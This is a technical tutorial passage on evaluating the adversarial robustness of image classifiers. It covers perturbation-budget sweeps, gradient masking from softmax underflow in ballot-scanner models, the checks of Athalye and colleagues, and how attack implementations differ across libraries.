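Some flat or rising accuracy curves are easy to fix. An iterative attack visits many points and should return one that causes an error, even if it isn't the last. In the one-pixel example, steps of 0.1 would take the pixel from 0.4 to 0.5, where the model already makes an error. If the gradient stayed positive, later steps would carry the pixel past 0.8 and the final point would fail, but the attack could still return the point at 0.5. FGSM takes only one step, so the evaluator has to test several shorter distances in the same direction.

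An attack that succeeds within a smaller budget remains valid at a larger one, because the larger feasible set contains the smaller. Suppose a model classifies 100 images correctly. An attack breaks 40 of them at 4/255, and at 8/255 it breaks 30 of the same images and 15 others. The accuracies are 60% and 55%, which look like a normal decline. Including all 40 earlier successes lowers the accuracy at 8/255 to 45%.

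An accuracy curve that reuses successes from smaller budgets can never rise, so it can't reveal an attack that gets worse as ε grows. The raw results for each image are therefore worth recording too. In this example, they show that the attack failed at 8/255 on ten images where it had succeeded at 4/255, which the raw averages alone would hide.

### Scaling the steps

If the step size grows with the budget, as in Trinh and colleagues' version of PGD, the attack can cross the whole interval at any ε, but larger steps can jump over narrow adversarial regions. In the one-pixel example, class B's region is 0.3 wide, so a step of up to 0.3 can't jump over it, but a step of 0.5 would skip it by taking the pixel from 0.4 to 0.9.

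At large budgets, it is therefore safer to increase the number of steps as well. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the steps and checking whether the attack success rate rises. In a budget sweep, this check is most useful at the largest ε, where a fixed number of steps is most likely to be too small.

### Minimum-distance attacks

Attacks such as FAB and Carlini-Wagner look for the smallest change that causes an error, so one run covers every budget. The run gives a distance for each image, and accuracy at ε is the share of images that the model classifies correctly and whose distance is greater than ε. Suppose the distances for five correctly classified images are 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.08. Accuracy is then 80% at ε = 0.015, 40% at 0.03 and 0% at 0.08. The curve never rises, and unreachable budgets don't cause problems, but the curve will be too high if the attack misses closer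 adversarial examples.

Fixed-budget attacks can produce the same kind of curve if the evaluator searches for the smallest successful ε for each image. Dong and colleagues did this with a binary search and found a median distance of 0.030 for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network under an iterative attack. The network's accuracy at 8/255, or about 0.031, was 48.3%, as expected just above the budget at which the attack succeeds on half of the images.

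Their curves also show why one budget isn't enough to rank two models. They compared this network with one trained by TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances accuracy against robustness. The TRADES network was more accurate under white-box attack at ε = 0.05 but less accurate at ε = 0.15. They used the same number of iterations at every budget, so some of the reversal could be because the attack worked less well at 0.15.

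### HORNET

*HORNET* (Wu, Cinà and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that works with any fixed-budget attack. The search starts with a small ε and doubles it until the attack succeeds. It then repeatedly tries the midpoint between the largest budget known to fail and the smallest known to succeed, and keeps the successful example with the smallest change. For instance, the attack might fail at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255 and succeed at 8/255. If it then succeeds at 6/255 and fails at 5/255, the smallest successful budget found is 6/255.

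The midpoint search assumes that an attack that fails at one budget will also fail at every smaller one. This is true of a perfect attack but not of one that overshoots. In the one-pixel example, a plain binary search between 0 and 1 would try 0.5 first, where FGSM fails, and then try only larger budgets, where FGSM always fails. Doubling from 0.05 avoids this because it reaches 0.1, where FGSM succeeds. HORNET's small starting budget is therefore an important safeguard, though it can't guarantee finding the smallest ε for a more irregular model.

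Wu and colleagues designed HORNET for transfer attacks. It computes each perturbation on a source model and tests it on the target up to 20 times. With PGD, it succeeded on 93.5% to 100% of the images for four CIFAR-10 targets, while six ordinary minimum-distance attacks transferred at most 5.6% of the time. The comparison favours HORNET because it can keep increasing the budget until the target makes an error, whereas the other attacks stop once they fool the source model. Carlini and colleagues recommend judging attacks that have no fixed budget by the distance they need, because such attacks should have a high success rate anyway.

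A fifth target tries to remove perturbations before classifying an image. Against this target, HORNET with PGD succeeded on only 53.5% of the images when it used one source model, but on 98.6% when it used several. A better attack could therefore succeed on most of the images where the first one had failed.

A direct minimum-distance attack is usually the better choice for an evaluator with white-box access. Wu and colleagues scored each attack by how close its curve came to the best results of all the attacks combined, with 1 as the highest score. When the source and target were the same model, HORNET with PGD scored 0.70, while the three best minimum-distance attacks, including FAB, scored 0.97 or 0.98.

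## Telling a weak attack from a robust model

When accuracy stays high under attack, either the model is robust to small changes or the attack missed adversarial examples within the perturbation budget. A common cause of such misses is gradient masking, in which the gradients the attack uses are zero or misleading. Masking doesn't protect a model for long, because an attacker can switch to another loss, use another model's gradients, or use a method that doesn't need gradients.

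*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and attacks adapted to each defence broke six of these completely and one partially. Some of the seven contained an operation without a useful derivative. Others added randomness, so the gradient varied between evaluations, or chained so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded.

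From these cases, Athalye and colleagues drew up five warning signs:

| Sign | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats an iterative one | The iterative attack can correct its course and should do better |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box one | The white-box attacker knows everything the black-box attacker knows, and more |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none | A useful gradient should be a better guide than chance |
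| An attack with an unlimited budget succeeds on fewer than 100% of images | The attacker can replace the image with one from any class |
| A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate | A larger feasible set should normally contain more adversarial examples |

Two of these signs concern the budget. If any accuracy remains under an unlimited budget, the attack has failed, because true robust accuracy there is zero. A plateau in accuracy as the budget grows is weaker evidence of failure, because true robust accuracy may also level off.

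### Ballot classifiers with impossible accuracies

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025), a study of ballot scanners, contains both real and false plateaus. Its classifiers were trained to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot, using greyscale images of 40 × 50 pixels. One training set held 42,679 images of clearly empty or clearly filled bubbles. The other added 423,703 artificial marginal marks, which lie close to the border between the two classes.

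Mahmood and colleagues trained six kinds of classifier on each set: a linear support vector machine (SVM), three convolutional networks (SimpleCNN, VGG-16 and ResNet-20) and two vision transformers (CaiT and Twins). None had a defence. For each trained classifier, they chose 500 marked and 500 empty bubbles that it classified correctly, then ran APGD with L∞ budgets from 4/255 to 255/255. They ran the attack once with the cross-entropy loss and once with a loss based on the difference between the two logits.

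The table gives robust accuracy for the classifiers that behaved oddly, and for one SVM.

| Classifier | Marginal marks in training? | Loss | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleCNN | Yes | Cross-entropy | 82.5% | 50.0% | 49.8% | 49.8% | 50.0% |
| | | Logit difference | 82.4% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SimpleCNN | No | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50.0% |
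| | | Logit difference | 100% | 100% | 100% | 58.4% | 0% |
| VGG-16 | Yes | Cross-entropy | 100% | 49.2% | 2.0% | 0% | 45.3% |
| | | Logit difference | 100% | 49.5% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20 | Yes | Cross-entropy | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| | | Logit difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20 | No | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | | Logit difference | 100% | 99.5% | 92.1% | 50.0% | 0% |
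| SVM | Yes | Either | 50.0% | 50.0% | 49.9% | 0% | 0% |

Several of the cross-entropy figures cannot be true accuracies, and we can tell this without running a second attack. A budget of 255/255 is effectively unlimited, so every figure above zero in the last column is due to the attack failing to find adversarial examples that exist.

The rising accuracy curves also cannot reflect real robustness, because an adversarial example that is valid at one budget remains valid at every larger one. For ResNet-20 with marginal marks, the attack broke 832 of the 1,000 images at 4/255 (16.8% accuracy) but left 647 unbroken at 16/255. At least 479 of those 647 images already had a known adversarial example. For VGG-16, the attack broke every image at 64/255 but failed on 453 of them at 255/255.

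If the sweep had stopped at 64/255, arithmetic alone would not have revealed that the attack on the other ResNet-20 was weak. Measured accuracy stays at 100% up to that budget, which is arithmetically possible. The logit-difference attack shows that true accuracy at 64/255 is at most 50%.

The errors also matter at small budgets. Mahmood and colleagues considered digital changes of up to 8/255 unnoticeable. At that budget, ResNet-20 with marginal marks kept 30.4% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack and 0% under the other attack.

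The valid range can't explain why one attack succeeded and the other plateaued, because the feasible sets were the same for both losses. This holds even though bubble images are mostly pale paper and dark ink, which have pixel values near the limits of that range.

### How the gradient disappears

The problem comes from the softmax, which turns a classifier's logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Mahmood and colleagues worked through the calculation for two similar images of marginal marks, A and B, both in the "marked" class. ResNet-20 produced a zero gradient for image A but not for image B.

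| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Logit for "marked" | 49.2 | 18.5 |
| Logit for "empty" | −48.6 | −18.1 |
| Gap between the logits | 97.8 | 36.6 |
| Probability of "empty" | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴³ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus the correct one:

```
gradient for "marked" = P(marked) − 1
gradient for "empty"  = P(empty) − 0
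```

For both images, the probability of "marked" is so close to 1 that it rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit precision, which makes the entry for "marked" zero. For image B, the entry for "empty" is tiny but nonzero, so PGD and APGD can still use its sign. For image A, the computer stores that entry as zero too. Backpropagation multiplies these zeros through every earlier layer, so the gradient for every pixel is zero and the attack doesn't move.

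Mahmood and colleagues attribute the zero for image A to underflow, which happens when a number is too small for the format. The probability, 3.4 × 10⁻⁴³, is below the smallest normal 32-bit number, about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸, but above the smallest "subnormal" one, about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. Subnormal numbers extend the range at reduced precision, and some hardware and software replace them with zero to save time. The probability becomes zero at a logit gap of about 87 on systems that discard subnormals and about 104 on systems that keep them. Image A's gap is 97.8, so the same attack on the same model could work on one system and fail on another.

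Counts of zero gradients match the odd accuracies well. In a separate test, Mahmood and colleagues ran 20 steps of PGD on 500 marked and 500 empty bubbles. For SimpleCNN trained without marginal marks, all 500 marked bubbles and none of the empty ones had a zero gradient at the first step, which fits the model's 50% accuracy at the full range. For ResNet-20 trained without marginal marks, all 1,000 images had a zero gradient, which fits its 100% accuracy.

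With marginal marks, 179 of ResNet-20's 1,000 images started with a zero gradient. PGD left 16.6% accuracy at every budget from 4/255 to 255/255, about what one would expect if it made the model misclassify every image it could change. APGD did much worse than PGD at larger budgets, where it left accuracy above 64%. Zero gradients at the start don't explain this difference. APGD's first step is 2ε long, so a larger budget may have moved images into regions where the classifier was again correct and certain, but Mahmood and colleagues did not test this.

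### A loss that uses the logits directly

The DLR loss in AutoAttack avoids the softmax, but it divides by the difference between the largest and third-largest logits, and a ballot classifier has only two. Mahmood and colleagues therefore kept only the numerator:

```
loss = (logit of the wrong class) − (logit of the true class)
```

For image A, the loss is −48.6 − 49.2 = −97.8. Its gradient with respect to the logits is +1 for the wrong class and −1 for the true class, however confident the model is, so it can't underflow at this step. The missing denominator would adjust for the scale of the logits, but that matters little for an L∞ attack that uses only the sign of the gradient.

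With this loss, accuracy never rose as the budget increased, and it reached 0% at 255/255 for all 12 combinations of classifier and greyscale training set. For the SVMs and transformers, the two losses gave similar results at most budgets. The largest difference was at 4/255 for Twins with marginal marks, where accuracy was 24.3% under cross-entropy and 1.1% under the logit difference.

### A plateau that is real

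The accuracy curve of the SVM trained with marginal marks looks as suspicious as SimpleCNN's. With both losses, accuracy was 50.0% at 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, 49.9% at 32/255, and zero at 64/255.

Half the bubbles in the main experiment survived the smaller budgets because marked bubbles need a larger budget than empty ones. In a separate test on empty bubbles alone, the attack reduced the SVM's accuracy to zero at 4/255, so the surviving half must be the marked bubbles. The attack succeeded on one of these once the budget reached 32/255, and on the other 499 once it reached 64/255.

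Because the SVM is linear, an evaluator can confirm such a plateau by direct calculation. The score is a weighted sum of the pixels, and an attack can change it by at most:

```
Σ |wᵢ| · min(ε, rᵢ)
```

Here wᵢ is the weight of pixel i, and rᵢ is how far that pixel can move in the harmful direction within the valid range. An image is robust at ε if this total is smaller than the margin by which the classifier gets it right. The clipped FGSM step achieves the maximum exactly, so a correctly implemented attack can't be weak against a linear classifier.

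No such formula exists for SimpleCNN. At 16/255 its accuracy was 50.0% under both losses, similar to the SVM's. At 32/255 its accuracy stayed level under cross-entropy but fell to zero under the other loss. Attacking with a second loss therefore sometimes shows where a plateau stops reflecting real robustness, though the plateau's shape doesn't show this.

### Defences that show none of the five signs

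Researchers now often cite passing all five checks as evidence that a defence doesn't mask gradients. Athalye and colleagues had warned that their list might be incomplete, and later work found large errors that the checks don't detect.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, 2022) studied Parametric Noise Injection, a defence that adds random noise inside a network and learns how much to add. According to the paper that introduced the defence, it shows none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues trained networks with and without the noise on 100 ImageNet classes, then attacked them with ten-step PGD. They also ran a version of the attack that averaged 25 gradients at each step, each computed with fresh noise.

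| Network and attack | Accuracy at 2/255 | Accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| No noise, PGD | 65.44% | 50.94% |
| Noise in the weights, PGD | 70.26% | 60.60% |
| Noise in the weights, PGD with averaged gradients | 62.70% | 44.50% |

Under ordinary PGD, the noise seemed to add almost ten percentage points of robustness at 4/255. With averaged gradients, the noisy network was more than six points worse than the one without noise. Popovic and colleagues tested four other ways of adding the noise to this network, all of which also fell below the noise-free baseline at both budgets.

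Averaging noisy gradients works because they still contain the useful direction. Suppose a pixel's gradient is +1 in 60% of evaluations and −1 in the rest. An attack that uses one evaluation moves the pixel the wrong way 40% of the time. An attack that averages 25 evaluations does so about 15% of the time.

Single gradients were still good enough for PGD to make progress, which is probably why the original checks found nothing. Popovic and colleagues took that part of the argument from the earlier paper and did not repeat the five checks on their own networks. The overestimate of 16 points at 4/255 does not depend on that part of the argument.

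### Imbalanced gradients

Even a model without randomness can pass the checks and still misdirect PGD. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, studied attacks that maximise the highest wrong logit minus the true one. The gradient of this loss is the sum of two parts, one that raises the wrong logit and one that lowers the true logit. If they point in opposite directions, the attack follows the larger one.

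For example, suppose that increasing a pixel's value lowers the true logit steeply at first, but the decline stops before any wrong class has the highest logit. Decreasing the value raises a wrong logit slowly, until it eventually becomes the highest. The combined gradient points toward higher pixel values because that is the best local direction, so the attack gets stuck on the side with no adversarial example even though every gradient it receives is correct.

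Ma and colleagues ran the five checks on four published CIFAR-10 defences. PGD beat FGSM on all four and also beat both black-box attacks. For images on which PGD had failed, 100,000 random samples per image found no adversarial examples. With ε = 255/255, PGD succeeded on 100% of the images. At the usual budget of 8/255, however, its results were far too favourable to the defences:

| Model | PGD success with ε = 255/255 | Accuracy at 8/255, PGD | Accuracy at 8/255, AutoAttack |
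|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-Interp | 100% | 73.05% | 36.46% |
| FeaScatter | 100% | 69.35% | 36.65% |
| Bilateral | 100% | 61.20% | 36.61% |
| Sense | 100% | 60.61% | 34.19% |

PGD overestimated the accuracy of some networks by 25 to 37 percentage points, which was enough to reverse a ranking. A network with standard adversarial training had 45.32% accuracy under PGD and 44.45% under AutoAttack. Adv-Interp's accuracy was almost 28 points higher than this network's under PGD but 8 points lower under AutoAttack.

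Success at the full range shows only that the attack can find an error when it may use any valid image. An attack that follows a poor direction may still succeed there but fail at 8/255. Ma and colleagues used this single run to check both of the signs that concern the budget, so it is unclear whether testing intermediate budgets would have shown anything unusual.

More computation helped little. On 1,000 test images, PGD with 100 restarts of 400 steps each still left Adv-Interp with 70.70% accuracy. Changing the loss worked better. For its first 20 steps, Ma and colleagues' attack uses only one of the gradient's two parts, switching parts at each restart. It then uses the full loss for the remaining 80 steps. This attack lowered Adv-Interp's accuracy to 45.07%. AutoAttack lowered it further, mainly because it targets specific wrong classes one at a time.

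They traced part of the problem to label smoothing, a training technique that discourages a network from giving all its confidence to one class. In their test, it weakened PGD without making an undefended network any more robust. The network originally had 0% accuracy under both PGD and their own attack. When they retrained it with label smoothing, it had 10.86% accuracy under PGD but still 0% under their own attack.

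### Automated checks

A low success rate gives little information about what went wrong, so *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) introduces six tests that examine what happens while an attack runs.

| What the test looks for | Threshold | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No gradient | The gradient is zero or its computation fails | Use an approximate derivative for the faulty component |
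| Unstable loss | The loss changes by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points within an L2 distance of 0.001 | Average over random changes |
| Discarded success | The final image fails, but an earlier one succeeded | Return the best image |
| Unfinished search | The last ten steps bring at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Use more or larger steps |
| Wrong target | The attack fools a simplified copy of the model but not the model itself | Attack the complete model |
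| Failure without a budget | An attack with an unlimited budget fails | Change the loss |

The tests for missing gradients, unstable losses and unlimited budgets run on only ten images, and a single failure counts as a warning. For the ballot classifiers, the missing-gradient test would have found the problem before any sweep.

The test for discarded successes exposed a programming fault shared in 2021 by the PGD implementations in four popular libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks). They returned the last image even if an earlier one had fooled the model.

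Pintor and colleagues tried the tests on defences with known evaluation errors. One ensemble of networks had 48% accuracy under the original ten-step PGD attack, but the search had not finished on any image. Increasing the number of steps to 100 reduced accuracy to zero.

Their results also show why no single loss is enough. On 100 images per model, they ran APGD with both of AutoAttack's losses:

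| Defence | Cross-entropy | DLR |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 99% | 0% |
| A detector by Yu and colleagues | 3% | 68% |
| Deep neural rejection | 2% | 20% |

Defensive distillation trains a network to be extremely confident, which causes the same kind of numerical failure as in the ballot classifiers. DLR was the weaker loss on deep neural rejection. This defence often gives all classes nearly the same score, so DLR's denominator becomes extremely small and the loss stops being useful.

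The unlimited-budget test is a poor measure of how large the error in a model's measured robustness is. A failed test proves that something is wrong with the attack, but the error at the usual budget may be small. APGD failed the test on at least two of ten images for each of six published robust models, and Pintor and colleagues concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. For one of these models, by Carmon and colleagues, the attack failed on three or four images, depending on the loss. Yet when Ma and colleagues tested a model trained with the same method, its accuracy was 61.99% under PGD and 59.53% under their strongest ensemble of attacks, a drop of about 2.5 points. The four models with imbalanced gradients passed the unlimited-budget test on every image, but their accuracy dropped by at least ten times as much.

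Some authors instead examine the gradients near each image. *DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) argues that its defence, which picks at random from a set of learned image filters, doesn't mask gradients. The paper compares the computed gradient with the measured change in the loss along random directions and reports a median mismatch between 0.005 and 0.008. But with the paper's median gradient norm of 1.67 and a standard image of 224 × 224 × 3 values, the slope along a random direction is typically only about 1.67/√150,528, or 0.004. A computed gradient of zero would therefore have produced a mismatch of similar size.

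Their plot of the loss around an image looks smooth, but it covers an L2 distance of only 3/255 in each direction. An L∞ attack with a budget of 4/255 can move such an image an L2 distance of about 6, several hundred times as far. Smoothness this close to the image can't rule out the problem Ma and colleagues found, in which an attack moves in the wrong direction.

Guesmi and Shafique's attacks are better evidence. On one network, their defence kept 60.19% accuracy under PGD with averaged gradients when the attack ignored the filters' derivatives. When the attack used them, accuracy was 53.78%, which is the relevant figure.

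### One attack in several libraries

Two evaluators who both report "APGD" may have run attacks of very different strength. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks. It allowed each implementation at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image and scored its accuracy curve against the best results of all the attacks combined. A score of 100% means no other attack found a smaller successful change on any image.

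| Attack and dataset | Implementation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| APGD in L1, CIFAR-10 | Original code | 90.9% |
| | ART | about 26% |
| APGD in L∞, ImageNet | Original code | 39.1% |
| | AdvLib | 97.0% |

On CIFAR-10, ART's version started from five random points by default, while the original started from one. More restarts normally strengthen an attack, but here they used up the allowance before the attack could try smaller perturbation budgets. On ImageNet, the original code used the cross-entropy loss by default and AdvLib used DLR, which led to a 58-point gap between two versions of the same attack.

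Cinà and colleagues also measured attack success with an unlimited perturbation budget, where a rate below 100% points to a fault. ART's APGD reached 94.5% in L∞ on CIFAR-10, its L2 version of DeepFool reached 84.9%, and Foolbox's version of the boundary attack B&B reached 38% to 43%, depending on the norm. The cap on computation may explain some of these failures, but they would distort an evaluation whatever their cause.

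An odd result in the ballot study may also come from differences in code. On ResNet-20 without marginal marks, three iterative attacks with cross-entropy left accuracy at 100% for every budget, while FGSM reduced it to 92.4% at 32/255, 50% at 64/255 and zero at 255/255. This is an extreme case of the first of Athalye and colleagues' signs. But FGSM can't change an image whose gradient is exactly zero either. Its results are almost identical to those of APGD with the logit difference, so the FGSM run probably computed a usable gradient in some way that the three cross-entropy attacks did not. Mahmood and colleagues do not explain the difference.

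### What an evaluator should report

An evaluation should state the valid range and the units of ε, because the same number can mean different budgets. Mahmood and colleagues trained their convolutional networks on pixel values from 0 to 1 but Twins on values from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 on the first scale is 8 on the second, so a script that used 8/255 for both would barely have changed the Twins inputs.

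The report should also state whether the attack clips to the valid range at every step, and whether it does so before or after enforcing the budget. In L1 and L2, this order changes how much of the budget the attack can use, and in L∞ it changes the result if the limits are wrong. As printed, Ma and colleagues' algorithm enforces the budget at every step but clips to the valid range only once, at the end. The attack may therefore select its best image using a loss that changes when the image is clipped. This probably matters little on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 but could matter a great deal on MNIST at 0.3.

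Without the step size and the number of steps, a reader can't tell how far the attack could move an input. For example, PGD's result on ResNet-20 stayed at 16.6% across the sweep of budgets. Zero gradients explain this well, but short steps might also have contributed. Mahmood and colleagues give PGD's settings only for their count of zero gradients, where 20 steps of 0.00155 add up to 0.031, or about 8/255. If they used the same settings in the sweep, raising the budget above that would have made little difference even with perfect gradients.

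The evaluator can tell whether the attack changed the image by measuring how much of the budget it used. When the gradient is zero, the final image is the same as the starting image, whatever ε is. Mahmood and colleagues noticed this in their pictures, where the visible noise did not increase with the budget. If the attack has a random start, the evaluator should also measure the distance from the starting point, because the random noise alone can use much of an L∞ budget.

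A sweep of perturbation budgets should run from zero to the full input range, even if no real attacker would make such large changes. The correct result at the largest budget is known in advance, so that budget is the easiest test of the attack. For a two-class problem with equal numbers of images in each class, a budget of 128/255 provides another test, since accuracy can't exceed 50% there. The smaller budgets show how much the results depend on the choice of ε. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) points out that an attack can do well at one budget and poorly at another.

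At least one of the losses should use the logits directly, and the report should list each loss, the software library and its version. If the model contains randomness, the number of gradients averaged at each step matters as much as the number of steps. An image should count as robust only if every attack on it fails.

A gradient-free attack can succeed where backpropagation fails to produce useful gradients. RobustBench flags an evaluation as potentially flawed when Square Attack, AutoAttack's random search, finds a lower accuracy than the gradient attacks. But a gradient-free attack still needs a loss to compare candidate images, and a bad loss can make it fail too. In 32-bit arithmetic, the cross-entropy loss of a two-class model rounds to zero once the correct class's logit exceeds the other by about 17, so a random search using that loss could not rank candidate images that all exceed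 that gap.

Ma and colleagues measured a similar effect with SPSA, which estimates gradients from the model's outputs. Against Adv-Interp, SPSA succeeded on 24.8% of images with an ordinary loss and on 40.3% with their two-stage loss. The evaluator should therefore run the gradient-free attack with a logit-based loss. The evaluator should also report how many queries the attack used, since a random search that stops early will make a model look robust too.
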